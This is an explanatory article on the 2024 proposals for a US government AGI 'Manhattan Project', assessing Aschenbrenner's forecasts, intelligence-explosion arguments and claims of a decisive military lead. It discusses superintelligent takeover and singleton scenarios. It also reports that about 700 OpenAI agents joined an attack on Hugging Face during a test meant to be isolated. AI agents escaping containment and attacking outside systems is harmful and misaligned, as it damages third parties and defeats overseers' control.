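# Calls for a United States national AGI project in 2024 and their reception

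## What was proposed in 2024 and the ideas behind it

In 2024, a former researcher at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, and a commission that advises Congress each argued that the United States should launch a national effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) before China did. AGI here means AI that does cognitive work as well as people do across nearly all domains. Both cited the Manhattan Project, which produced the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, as a precedent.

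The researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, published a 165-page series of essays online in June. In *The Project*, the fourth part of *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that a government-led AGI effort would be under way by 2027 or 2028. The leading companies would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He insisted that his main claim was descriptive, but the essay is hard to read only as a forecast, since he also judged The Project "the only sane one" of the options and wrote that, if it was coming regardless, it would be better to start early. His reason, set out in *The Free World Must Prevail*, another essay in the series, was that superintelligence (AI far beyond the best human minds) would bring a decisive military advantage, comparable perhaps only with nuclear weapons.

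The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body, sent its annual report to Congress on 19 November 2024. Its mandate is to report on how trade and economic ties with China affect national security (*2024 Executive Summary*, 2024). The first of the 32 items in the *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024) is that Congress establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to and acquire AGI. The Commission wanted long-term contracts for AI, cloud and data centre companies. It also wanted the Defense Department to give AI supplies a DX rating, the higher of two priority ratings, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before others.

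### Where the terms come from

Much of the vocabulary of the debate comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute when he published *Superintelligence* (2014). The book describes what people now call AGI as machines that match humans in general intelligence, by which Bostrom meant common sense and an effective ability to learn, reason and plan across a wide range of domains. Definitions have multiplied since. Aschenbrenner's practical test was whether models could do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. He thought it "strikingly plausible" that they could by 2027, in a line quoted by Axios in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*. The Commission set a much higher bar, defining AGI as systems that surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which most writers would call superintelligence.

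Superintelligence is a loose term. Bostrom's preliminary definition was intellects that "greatly outperform the best current human minds" across many very general cognitive domains. It specifies many domains because computers have long beaten people at single ones, such as arithmetic and chess. Wilks (2019), a computer scientist critical of Bostrom's book, noted that Bostrom concedes the definition is vague.

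An intelligence explosion is the supposed route from AGI to superintelligence. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965, in a passage Bostrom reprints, that because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine that surpassed people at all such work could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones again, leaving human intelligence far behind. Good added the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell its makers how to keep it under control. Bostrom saw no reason why progress should pause at the human level. Good's argument started from a single machine, but Aschenbrenner, in *Situational Awareness*, imagined hundreds of millions of AGIs doing AI research at once and compressing a decade of progress in algorithms into a year or less.

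Whoever came out of such an explosion first might hold what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. Readers have disagreed from the start about whether history offers an example. In the comments under *Superintelligence 7* (2014), KatjaGrace's reading-group post on that part of the book, one participant proposed the first atomic bombs, because the United States could have struck Soviet cities while it alone had them. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered after losing a large part of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942, so the ruin of a few more cities would hardly have defeated it. These are amateurs' counterfactuals and can't be checked, but the United States did have a monopoly on the bomb for four years, until the Soviet test of 1949, and did not dominate the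 world at the end of it. Another commenter attributed this partly to caution, arguing that a government would decline a gamble with even odds of hegemony or ruin, while an AI without such aversion to risk might take it.

Bostrom calls the world order that might follow a singleton, a term he had used before the book. *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines it as an order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. That agency could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form. In one route he described, an agency gains a decisive lead through a breakthrough in AI and uses its superiority to stop others from catching up. Aschenbrenner does not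 use the word in *The Project*, but he wanted the United States to develop, and if necessary enforce, a nonproliferation regime for superintelligence, which is close to the same mechanism.

Bostrom saw attractions in a singleton, above all that it could end dangerous arms races. But he noted that if it went bad, a whole civilisation would go bad with it, with no neighbouring state to overtake it or take in its refugees. He also warned that trying to create one by force while opponents still had significant power could itself be harmful and risky.

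### Rules for companies, 2021 to 2023

Little of this figured in the policy work that came just before the essay. Between 2021 and 2023, people working on AI governance turned to the companies at the frontier, because training the most capable models had grown so expensive that only a handful of firms could do it, and a regulator could in principle monitor them all. The releases of ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023 brought legislators into the discussion. In *Frontier AI Regulation* (July 2023), Markus Anderljung, Joslyn Barnhart, Anton Korinek and colleagues argued for regulating these models because dangerous abilities can emerge unexpectedly, misuse is hard to prevent after release, and the abilities spread quickly to others. They proposed safety standards, registration and reporting requirements, and enforcement that might include licensing. That month, seven AI companies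 made voluntary safety commitments to the White House.

All of it assumed that companies would keep building the systems and that governments would supervise them. Aschenbrenner called this a "category error". He thought regulation might suit a world where AI developed more slowly, but he found it "insane" to suppose that the US government would leave superintelligence to a San Francisco start-up. He expected the months around an intelligence explosion to feel like fighting a war, with hard decisions to make every week on ambiguous data and no time to get a standard through a bureaucracy.

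### The original Manhattan Project

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, which the physicist Leo Szilard had drafted, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. Roosevelt formed an Advisory Committee on Uranium, but little happened for two years. Aschenbrenner recounts this period in *The Project* and notes that Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 in research funding, about $135,000 in today's money. Szilard believed that official slowness had delayed the work by at least a year. In 1941 British scientists concluded that a bomb was feasible, but the American committee did not act on their findings for months. The full effort began in December 1941.

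The Manhattan Project then grew very fast. The Army took it over in 1942 and put Leslie Groves, an engineer officer, in command. Groves chose the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer to direct the laboratory at Los Alamos. At its peak in 1944 the project employed nearly 130,000 people, and it cost about $2 billion in the money of the time. About nine-tenths of that went into factories and the production of uranium and plutonium, much of it under contract with private firms, and the Los Alamos laboratory took a much smaller share. Boeing's B-29 bomber programme cost more than the whole project.

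Aschenbrenner expected Washington to ignore AGI until leading scientists, executives and officials agreed that it was close, and then to act all at once, as it had in 1941 and in the spring of 2020, when Congress appropriated more than a tenth of GDP within weeks of dismissing Covid. These two cases only loosely support his claim about how American governments behave in emergencies, and they leave out the emergencies that officials saw coming and never acted on.

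Aschenbrenner did not want to copy the Manhattan Project's secrecy. He wrote that Congress and even the vice-president had known nothing of the project, and he suggested that this time the Senate should confirm the key officials. He overstated the history slightly, since the War Department told a few congressional leaders about the project in 1944 to keep it funded. Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president in April 1945.

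The analogy is weakest on ownership. No company had a bomb programme for Roosevelt to take over, whereas by 2024 private companies held the models, the staff and most of the computing power. Aschenbrenner acknowledged this difference in a footnote. Private firms make parts for nuclear weapons but may never possess a finished one, and by that standard his proposed project was "unprecedentedly privatized". The rival's role is also relevant to the analogy. Fear of a German bomb started the Manhattan Project, which continued after Allied investigators found in late 1944 that Germany was nowhere near having one.

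### Earlier proposals, for safety and for a lead

Others had called for the state to take over AGI development before Aschenbrenner did, mostly for a different purpose. In April 2023 Ian Hogarth, an investor in AI start-ups who soon afterwards became chair of the British government's AI taskforce, suggested an idea he called the Island in a Financial Times article, "We must slow down the race to God-like AI". Researchers could build God-like AI only inside one highly secure facility, cut off from outside networks, and governments would outlaw every other attempt. No system would leave the Island for commercial use until its makers could show that it was safe.

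A month later, Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, published "We Need a Manhattan Project for AI Safety" in Politico. He wanted the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to disclose their plans to the government in confidence and agree on common safety protocols. He also wanted the riskiest experiments to take place in government data centres under tight security. In August 2023, also in Politico, Charles Jennings, a former chief executive of an AI company, went further and called nationalisation the only way to control AI. His model was the government's control of nuclear technology.

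These three plans share little with the 2024 proposals beyond a name or an analogy. Hogarth, Hammond and Jennings saw competition between developers as the danger, and they wanted the state to stop it or at least get the competitors talking. None of their plans depended on China being behind. A project meant to gain a lead instead accepts the race and measures success by the size of that lead.

That second purpose came into Republican politics in the summer of 2024. In July the Washington Post reported that allies of Donald Trump, then a candidate for president, had drafted an executive order on AI that would start a series of "Manhattan Projects" for military technology and review regulations the drafters considered burdensome. As the Post described it, the plan was about weapons and defence contracts, not a single effort to reach AGI.

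Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to win the race to superintelligence and to develop it safely. He argued that a government project would protect the model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, put superintelligence under a lawful chain of command, and give the country a lead, part of which it could use to solve safety problems. Without that lead, he thought, there would be no time for caution. The Commission's recommendation calls for a race to AGI but does not mention safety.

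### How the essay spread

Aschenbrenner came from the same circles as the people who had been arguing for caution. Sharon Goldman (2025) traced his career for Fortune in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit*. He was born in Germany to two doctors, entered Columbia University at 15 and graduated top of his class at 19. There he helped found a chapter of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk. He then worked at the FTX Future Fund, cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried's charity, until Bankman-Fried's business collapsed in November 2022. In 2023 he joined OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which studied how people might control AI systems much smarter than themselves.

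OpenAI fired him in April 2024 for leaking internal information. He said the leak was a brainstorming document on safety and security that he had sent to three outside researchers for comments, which he called normal practice at the company. He believed the real cause was an earlier memo in which he had called OpenAI's protection against foreign theft of its secrets "egregiously insufficient". OpenAI replied that his security concerns "did not lead to his separation" and disputed much of what he had since claimed. No outside party has settled the dispute, which bears on the essay because the theft of secrets by China is one of his main arguments against leaving AGI to private laboratories. Within weeks of his dismissal, both leaders of the superalignment team had left and OpenAI had dissolved the team.

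Aschenbrenner published the essays two months after he was fired, and launched an investment fund at the same time. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster and friend of his, released an interview with him the same day, *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, which ran for about four and a half hours. In it, Patel named the fund's first backers: Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, and the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. About 40 minutes of the interview covered whether the state or private companies should lead AI development, and about 11 covered the fund. The fund buys shares in chip, power and infrastructure companies that stand to gain if AI grows as Aschenbrenner predicts. By October 2025 it managed more than $1.5 billion.

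Leopold Aschenbrenner stood to profit if people believed his forecast. Axios pointed this out in June 2024 and added that most experts did not share his confidence that current language models would lead to AGI. The conflict of interest is real but smaller than it seems, because his fund needs AI spending to rise and does not need a government project. According to Goldman, some former colleagues and safety researchers were angry because they thought he had turned their warnings into a sales pitch, and they feared that talk of a race with China would help cause one.

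The essays also reached people whom earlier writing on AI safety had seldom reached. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who had overlapped with Aschenbrenner at OpenAI, told Goldman that he had expected "some general or national security person" to read the text and conclude that it called for action. A veteran of AI governance told her that the ideas had long been common wisdom inside the leading companies and that Aschenbrenner's achievement was packaging them. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum by July, accepts his main premises about investment and progress but disputes some of his conclusions. On 25 September Ivanka Trump, the former president's daughter, recommended the essays on X, six weeks before her father won the election.

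It is harder to say how much the essays influenced the Commission's November recommendation. Goldman reported that policymakers and national security officials had passed them around, but she named no one, and the recommendation does not mention Aschenbrenner. In *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI*, a thread on the same forum, one commenter blamed the movement's carelessness, since many important people had read his essays, but then conceded that the background work predated him. The July draft order is consistent with that last point, since the idea of "Manhattan Projects" was circulating among Trump's allies within six weeks of the essays' publication. By the following spring, readers had come to treat the texts as a set. The footnotes on one page of *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how such a programme could protect itself from spies and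 sabotage, cite the Commission's report, Ivanka Trump's post and the essays together.

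## The argument that a lead in superintelligence would be decisive

Aschenbrenner's case for a government project depends on a chain of forecasts. He predicts that AI will be able to do an AI researcher's work by about 2027 and that an intelligence explosion will follow soon afterwards. The resulting superintelligence would then bring similarly rapid progress in military research, and the country that had it could defeat any rival, even one with nuclear weapons.

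Each forecast depends on the one before it. He allowed for some error, since he thought the conclusion would hold even if the intelligence explosion took a few years. But he was asking the country to spend trillions of dollars on the basis of all the forecasts together, so each one needs its own evidence.

### AGI by 2027

In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first essay of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner made his forecast by "counting the OOMs", or orders of magnitude (factors of ten), of growth in effective compute. Effective compute is the computing power used to train a model multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency. Training compute had grown by about half an order of magnitude, or roughly threefold, a year. Algorithms had improved at a similar rate, so after four years the same result took about a hundredth of the computing power. He estimated that effective compute grew by 4.5 to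 6 orders of magnitude from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-4 in 2023. He expected it to grow by another 3 to 6 in the four years to the end of 2027, with a best guess of 5, or 100,000-fold.

To turn this number into a forecast of ability, he compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, and reasoned that another jump of the same size should produce something like an expert with a doctorate. He also expected progress from "unhobbling," which meant removing the limitations that keep a model from using abilities it already has, for example by letting it work through a problem step by step or giving it a web browser. By 2027 he expected a "drop-in remote worker" that could work on its own for weeks and return a finished project. He admitted that the error bars were large, and he saw a real chance that progress would stall because companies were running out of internet text to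 train on.

Two months later, Kannegieter (2024) replied in *AI Timelines and National Security* on the legal website Lawfare. He objected to the comparison with children because models and people have such different strengths. A typical student can't write a shopping list in iambic pentameter, but you can trust the student not to invent court cases for a legal brief. He also denied that models could reason about situations missing from their training data. GPT-4 got fewer than one in ten sums right once the numbers reached five digits. On the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of visual puzzles, the best model scored 43% in July 2024, while people averaged 84%.

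Kannegieter also objected that good public text might run out by about 2028 and that experts never write down much of what they know. Models "hallucinate", or produce convincing falsehoods, and he argued that an automated researcher that built on its own fabrications would soon be useless. He noted that Aschenbrenner used the word "hallucination" only once in the series. He cited a survey in which AI researchers did not expect even odds of automating work like their own until about 2060.

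Aschenbrenner's comparison was also impossible to disprove with any result available in 2024. When GPT-4 failed at something a high-school student could do, he could attribute the failure to hobbling rather than to a lack of "raw intelligence".

Later test results support Aschenbrenner on most of this. OpenAI's o3 passed the human average on ARC in December 2024, and in July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, measured Claude Opus 5 at 97.5% (*Claude Opus 5*). The foundation has also built harder versions. On *ARC-AGI-3*, a set of unfamiliar interactive environments that people solve completely, the best model scored about 0.5% at the release in March 2026. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports that this model scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard set-up and 99.9% on one with memory features that OpenAI had designed. Kannegieter was right that models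 did badly on unfamiliar problems but wrong about how long that would last, although models have done badly at first on each new test.

Aschenbrenner also predicted that models would master GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions, within "the next generation or two". At the time, Claude 3 Opus scored about 60%, and specialists in the relevant field scored about 80%. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, the blogger Philipp Dubach (2026) checked this forecast and found that GPT-5 had scored 88.4% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 94.3%.

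Dubach was more impressed by Aschenbrenner's forecast about thinking time. Aschenbrenner wrote that a model able to spend millions of words on a problem, where GPT-4 could use a few hundred, would be vastly more capable. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first of the reasoning models that work this way, and Dubach credits Aschenbrenner with predicting a kind of model that did not yet exist. That is a little generous, because Aschenbrenner had worked at OpenAI until April 2024, and Reuters had reported on the company's reasoning project, Q*, in November 2023. Still, he made the forecast publicly and was right, and the reasoning models are the main reason Kannegieter's evidence went out of date so quickly.

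His forecasts about AI computing power, investment and revenue have a mixed record. He expected the largest training cluster to draw about one gigawatt in 2026. The largest in operation, xAI's Colossus 2, has a capacity of about 946 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (September 2026). He expected world investment in AI to reach about $500 billion in 2026. Four American companies alone planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year, though not all of that is for AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). Revenue has come more slowly. He thought that a large technology company might take in $100 billion a year from AI by about mid-2026, but Anthropic's annual rate was just over $65 billion at the end of July, according to Reuters' *Anthropic revenue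 run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (August 2026).

None of these numbers measures whether a model can do a researcher's job. The closest measure comes from METR, a nonprofit organisation that tests AI systems. Its "time horizon" is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated the time horizon of GPT-4 at about 3.5 minutes and that of GPT-5 at 214 minutes, and it later lowered some of the recent figures by up to a fifth. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), it estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure time horizons beyond 16 hours.

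Sixteen hours is two working days, while Aschenbrenner's remote worker was supposed to handle projects that take weeks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) put the doubling time for task length at roughly four months. At that rate, models would reach tasks ten times as long, about a working month, around the middle of 2027. His date was therefore still plausible in October 2026, though a model that fails at half of its projects would be a poor replacement for an employee. METR's tasks also have clear goals, which research often lacks.

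### A decade of progress in a year

In the second essay, *From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner argued that companies could automate AI research before most other work, because it takes place on computers and needs no robots or wet laboratories. He estimated that by 2027 they would have enough chips to run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers, assuming that a person thinks at about 100 tokens (fragments of words) a minute. When he wrote, a leading company had a few hundred researchers. He expected the automated researchers to soon work at 10 times human speed, and later perhaps at 100 times. He concluded that algorithms could improve by 5 orders of magnitude in a year, up from half an order of magnitude. He called this tenfold speed-up conservative, given a million times the research effort.

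Of the objections Aschenbrenner listed, he took most seriously the one that researchers need computing power for experiments, and 100 million automated researchers would share the same chips. He answered that they would waste far less computing power, because they could test ideas at small scale, check code exhaustively for bugs, and learn to predict which experiments were worth running. His friend James Bradbury had argued to him that tens of thousands of academics work on machine learning but contribute little to the most advanced models, which suggests that chips are scarcer than ideas. Aschenbrenner replied that most academics worked on the wrong problems and did not know what the companies knew. That may be true, but the academics also lacked the chips, so his reply does not refute Bradbury's point.

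Another worry is that an intelligence explosion would stall because ideas get harder to find. Aschenbrenner estimated this effect from recent progress, in which algorithms had improved by half an order of magnitude a year, or 100-fold over four years. He thought that a leading company's research staff had grown perhaps tenfold in that time. If 10 times the effort yields 100 times the efficiency, and that lets the same chips run 100 times as many automated researchers, then each round of progress makes a larger one possible.

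Aschenbrenner's argument credits all of the progress to people. By his own figures, training compute had also grown about 100-fold in four years, and the companies' computing power for experiments presumably grew with it. To see how much this matters, suppose progress equals L^a × C^b, where L is the growth in research labour, C is the growth in computing power for experiments, and a and b measure how much each contributes. If L is 10 and both C and progress are 100, then a + 2b = 2. If computing power contributed nothing, b would be 0, a would be 2, and Aschenbrenner's conclusion would follow easily.

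During an explosion the number of chips stays roughly fixed while the supply of automated labour grows. The process then feeds itself only if a is greater than 1, which requires b to be less than one half. If computing power mattered more than that, progress would surge and then fade. Aschenbrenner would answer that better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, which raises C without any new chips. If they raised C at the full rate, the condition would relax to b below 1, and an explosion would be much more likely. The dispute therefore depends on how much the experiments that matter must run at full scale, and outsiders have little data on that. Aschenbrenner cited economic modelling by Tom Davidson and Carl Shulman, and work by Epoch AI, that favoured explosive growth.

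He also pointed out that a process that fades could still lead to large gains. Even with a = 0.5, a million-fold increase in labour would produce a thousandfold gain, if the formula held over such a range.

He also gave a slower timetable for readers who doubted the fast one. In 2026 or 2027, AI systems working as engineers, but with blind spots, would speed up research by 1.5 to 2 times. A year later, systems that could do more than 90% of the work would speed it up by more than 3 times, and the tenfold speed-up would come in 2028 or 2029.

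By autumn 2026, the companies were describing something like the start of that timetable. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic said its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026. Its September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development said Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development work, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, though people still set the priorities. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, September 2026) reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed a person to step in.

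Independent evidence is scarcer and less favorable. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind unpublished research papers. The agents did all of the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Writing code is also only part of producing something useful. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI had raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but their software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). Their study covered software in general, but the results fit the pattern economists predict when a machine takes over part of a job and people remain the bottleneck for the rest. Aschenbrenner accepted that logic for anything short of full automation.

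If automated research had begun to speed up further AI research, progress should be accelerating. The best score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 it rose from 150 to 167, or about 16 points a year, which is close to the trend. The index measures released models, so it may miss an acceleration inside the companies, and OpenAI's pause of some of its training in the summer of 2026 may also have affected the scores. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". Public evidence shows that AI is doing more of the research, but not yet that the research is speeding up as a result.

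### The Gulf War comparison

Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence to speed up weapons research as automated researchers would speed up AI research, and to compress a century of progress in military technology into less than a decade. *Situational Awareness* uses the Gulf War of 1991 to illustrate the value of a technological lead. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and months to dig in. The American-led coalition had no great advantage in numbers, but its ground war lasted only 100 hours. The coalition suffered 292 deaths and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq suffered 20,000 to 50,000 deaths and lost more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributed this to a lead of 20 to 30 years in technology such as guided weapons, early stealth aircraft and better tank sights. He wrote that a lead of "a year or two or three" on superintelligence could be just as decisive.

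The arithmetic is consistent, because a century of progress in a decade is a tenfold speed-up, and a lead of two or three years would then be worth 20 or 30 years of ordinary research. But he also thought that "mere months" might be enough, and the Gulf War doesn't support that. Six months at the same rate would be worth about five years, and armies don't usually collapse because their equipment is five years behind. Iraq's defeat also isn't evidence about the weapons he relied on for the short lead, which were hacking that could shut down an enemy's forces, drone swarms that could threaten every opposing leader, and engineered diseases.

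The Gulf War is also a poor guide to how quickly a technical lead turns into military power. The Abrams tank entered service in 1980 and the F-117 stealth aircraft in 1983, so by 1991 American crews had trained with them for years. The United States took more than five months to move about half a million troops to the region, and its aircraft then bombed Iraqi forces for 38 days before the ground attack. The coalition already owned its advanced equipment in large numbers, while a country that had just built superintelligence would have designs that it still needed to manufacture.

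Technology may not explain most of the result. The political scientist Stephen Biddle argued in *Victory Misunderstood* (1996) that technology was decisive only in combination with Iraqi mistakes, such as badly prepared positions and failures to post sentries. He pointed out that US Marines with older tanks and lightly armoured vehicles also had very few losses against dug-in Iraqi units. If he is right, a more competent army with the same equipment would have done much better, and China is more likely than Iraq was to have such an army.

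A breakthrough can be slow to become a military force, as the atomic bomb was. The United States had about nine bombs in 1946, a year after Hiroshima, and still only about fifty in 1948.

Aschenbrenner answered that superintelligence would also solve manufacturing. Robots would build factories, which would build more robots, and output would grow by tens of percent a year until the leader had billions of drones. He conceded that robotics might cause "a few years of delay", because machines need testing in the physical world and the first robots must come from existing factories. That would be longer than most of the leads he was discussing, so a rival a few months behind would have its own superintelligence before the robot factories were running, unless the leader had gained a permanent lead by then.

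### Defeating a nuclear deterrent

Iraq had no nuclear weapons, but any state that the United States would race to superintelligence has them. Nuclear deterrence rests on the second strike, the ability to absorb an attack and still destroy the attacker. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, credit deterrence with preventing total war between the United States and the Soviet Union. A lead in AI therefore gives dominance over a nuclear power only if it can take away that power's second strike.

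Aschenbrenner claimed that a lead in superintelligence could overcome an adversary's nuclear deterrent. With a lead of a couple of years, he wrote, "it would simply be no contest". He expected better sensors to find even the quietest submarines and the trucks that carry mobile missiles. Millions or billions of mouse-sized drones would cross the border undetected, then locate and sabotage the nuclear forces. Factories would make thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. There might also be new methods, such as a way to switch off the weapons remotely.

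Disabling nuclear weapons by hacking is the least convincing of these. A commentary from the legal research group LawAI replies to Aschenbrenner that nuclear weapons are primitive by modern standards. The first ones contained no computers, and missiles can work with 1950s technology. A state that feared hacking could remove the software from its arsenal so that hackers could not disable it.

Finding the weapons is a better prospect. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that sharper sensors and more accurate missiles had already made nuclear forces much easier to destroy. Missile silos don't move, and China's submarines are noisier than American ones. But an attacker has to find nearly all the weapons at once, and the defender can use decoys, tunnels, jamming and frequent movement. In the Gulf War, American and allied aircraft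 controlled the sky and spent weeks looking for Iraq's mobile Scud missile launchers. The US Air Force's own study, the *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993), could not confirm that the aircraft had destroyed a single launcher. Sensors have improved greatly since then, and so have methods of hiding from them.

Aschenbrenner's evidence on missile defence was Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, when Israel and its allies reportedly stopped 99% of about 300 missiles and drones. Many of those were slow drones that took hours to arrive, and Iran had signalled the attack in advance. In October 2024 Iran fired about 180 ballistic missiles, and dozens got through. Even stopping 99% would be a poor result against nuclear weapons. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute counted about 600 Chinese warheads in 2025, so six would land if China launched them all. A country that attacked China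 would also have to rely on its defence working this well without being able to rehearse such a war.

In "The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?", published in Foreign Affairs in 2025, Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, who had worked on technology competition with China at the White House, considered whether AI could locate and destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once, disable the networks through which leaders command them, or make missile defence work. They concluded that deterrence would probably survive. In a podcast interview, *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* (2026), they said that if AI did undermine deterrence, one state could gain an unrivalled ability to threaten and coerce the others. They agree with Aschenbrenner about what would make a lead decisive, but disagree with him about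 whether AI will provide it.

Some analysts are closer to his side. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, a June 2026 article from the Foundation for American Innovation, accepts that a disarming strike is nearly impossible today, because attackers don't know where all the launchers and submarines are and their missiles can't hit every silo before it fires. The article suggests that AI-assisted research could change this by the mid-2030s. Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, also thinks such a strike is possible, depending on a nation's ability to design, field and deploy the necessary systems. Only the design is purely intellectual work. The sensors must be placed in the sea and the interceptors manufactured, and a rival that saw this happening could build more warheads or adopt a policy of launching on warning.

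A state that was falling behind could also attack first. Aschenbrenner noted in a footnote that such a state would have a strong incentive to disable its rival's AI clusters before the gap became permanent. His argument therefore includes a period in which the leader is threatening enough to provoke an attack but cannot yet stop one.

Cyber attack is the route to a decisive lead that needs the fewest factories, and the one official analysts have taken most seriously. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Jim Mitre (2025) asked senators what the government would do if a company could produce the equivalent of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of people, at the touch of a button. Mitre is a vice-president of RAND, a research organisation that advises the Defense Department, and his testimony drew on a paper he had written with Joel Predd.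 The paper puts "wonder weapons" first among its five problems, and The Washington Times (2025) reported that Mitre told the committee AGI "might enable" a large first-mover advantage through such a weapon. But the paper also argues that, apart from rare cases like nuclear weapons, breakthroughs have seldom changed the military balance at once, and that how well an institution adopts a technology has usually mattered more than who had it first.

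The cyber part of this argument became less hypothetical in 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 700 of OpenAI's agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a July test that was meant to be isolated. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cyber capability. These abilities are serious but well short of superintelligence, and a long way from disabling a military command system that its owners have cut off from the internet and backed up with radio links and couriers.

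RAND's later work proposes policies that do not depend on correct predictions. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) advise the United States to avoid strategic disaster on the way to AGI, however the technology develops. They do not present this as a way to win the race.

### How well each link holds

Aschenbrenner's forecast of general progress in AI has the most support. Computing power and benchmark scores have grown about as fast as he expected, and the length of tasks that models can complete has grown faster than most of his critics thought possible. As of October 2026, models could not do a researcher's whole job, but his forecast gave them until the end of 2027.

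His claim that automated research will speed up further research is untested. The companies have built the systems he described for the early part of his slower timetable, and progress has stayed on its earlier trend. That does not refute him, because he expected the large acceleration only after nearly full automation. Strong evidence for his claim would be capabilities improving clearly faster than the earlier trend at a company whose chip supply was growing no faster than before. If companies automated nearly all of the research and progress still did not speed up, that would be strong evidence against it.

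The weakest step in the argument is from superintelligence to victory over a nuclear power, especially the claim that a lead of months would be enough. Leopold Aschenbrenner supported it with the 1991 Gulf War, which was fought against a state without nuclear weapons and won with equipment that had been in service for years. The rest of the argument relies on inventions that nobody can yet describe, which makes it hard to disprove and a poor basis for planning. With a lead of several years, many of the obstacles to a decisive advantage, including the time it takes to build factories, might be overcome.

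## How a government AGI project was supposed to be organised

In Aschenbrenner's plan, The Project would build superintelligence and stop others from copying it. His essay on The Project in *Situational Awareness* covers how the effort would begin, who would join and why he thought only the state could guard it. He wrote much less about how it would run, and put off the details as "a story for another day".

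### From alarm to merger

Aschenbrenner thought a series of shocks would suddenly change minds in Washington. He expected companies worth $10 trillion to appear, along with a frightening demonstration, perhaps a model that helped a novice make a biological weapon or one that hacked critical systems on its own. He thought the discovery of Chinese spies inside the leading American AI companies could also prompt this change, since every senator would then have an opinion. He expected officials to be asking by about 2026 or 2027 whether the country needed an AGI Manhattan Project.

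In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, an event close to the hacking case. The government did not take over any company afterwards, though it had been reviewing new models before their release since June, according to *Will the AI frenzy add up to anything?*, a September column in the Hindustan Times. Minval Politika's summary of a *Foreign Affairs* analysis from about the same time suggests that the alarm went no further because such incidents are remote from most people's lives and have not yet caused great damage, which makes them unlikely to create lasting political pressure. The lack of a takeover is only mild evidence against Aschenbrenner's prediction, since he expected the project itself in 2027 or 2028.

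The companies would then merge "voluntarily" (his quotation marks). He compared the merger with the safety commitments AI companies made to the White House in 2023. Those commitments required little of the companies, but in a merger their shareholders would have to give up control of some of the most valuable businesses in the world.

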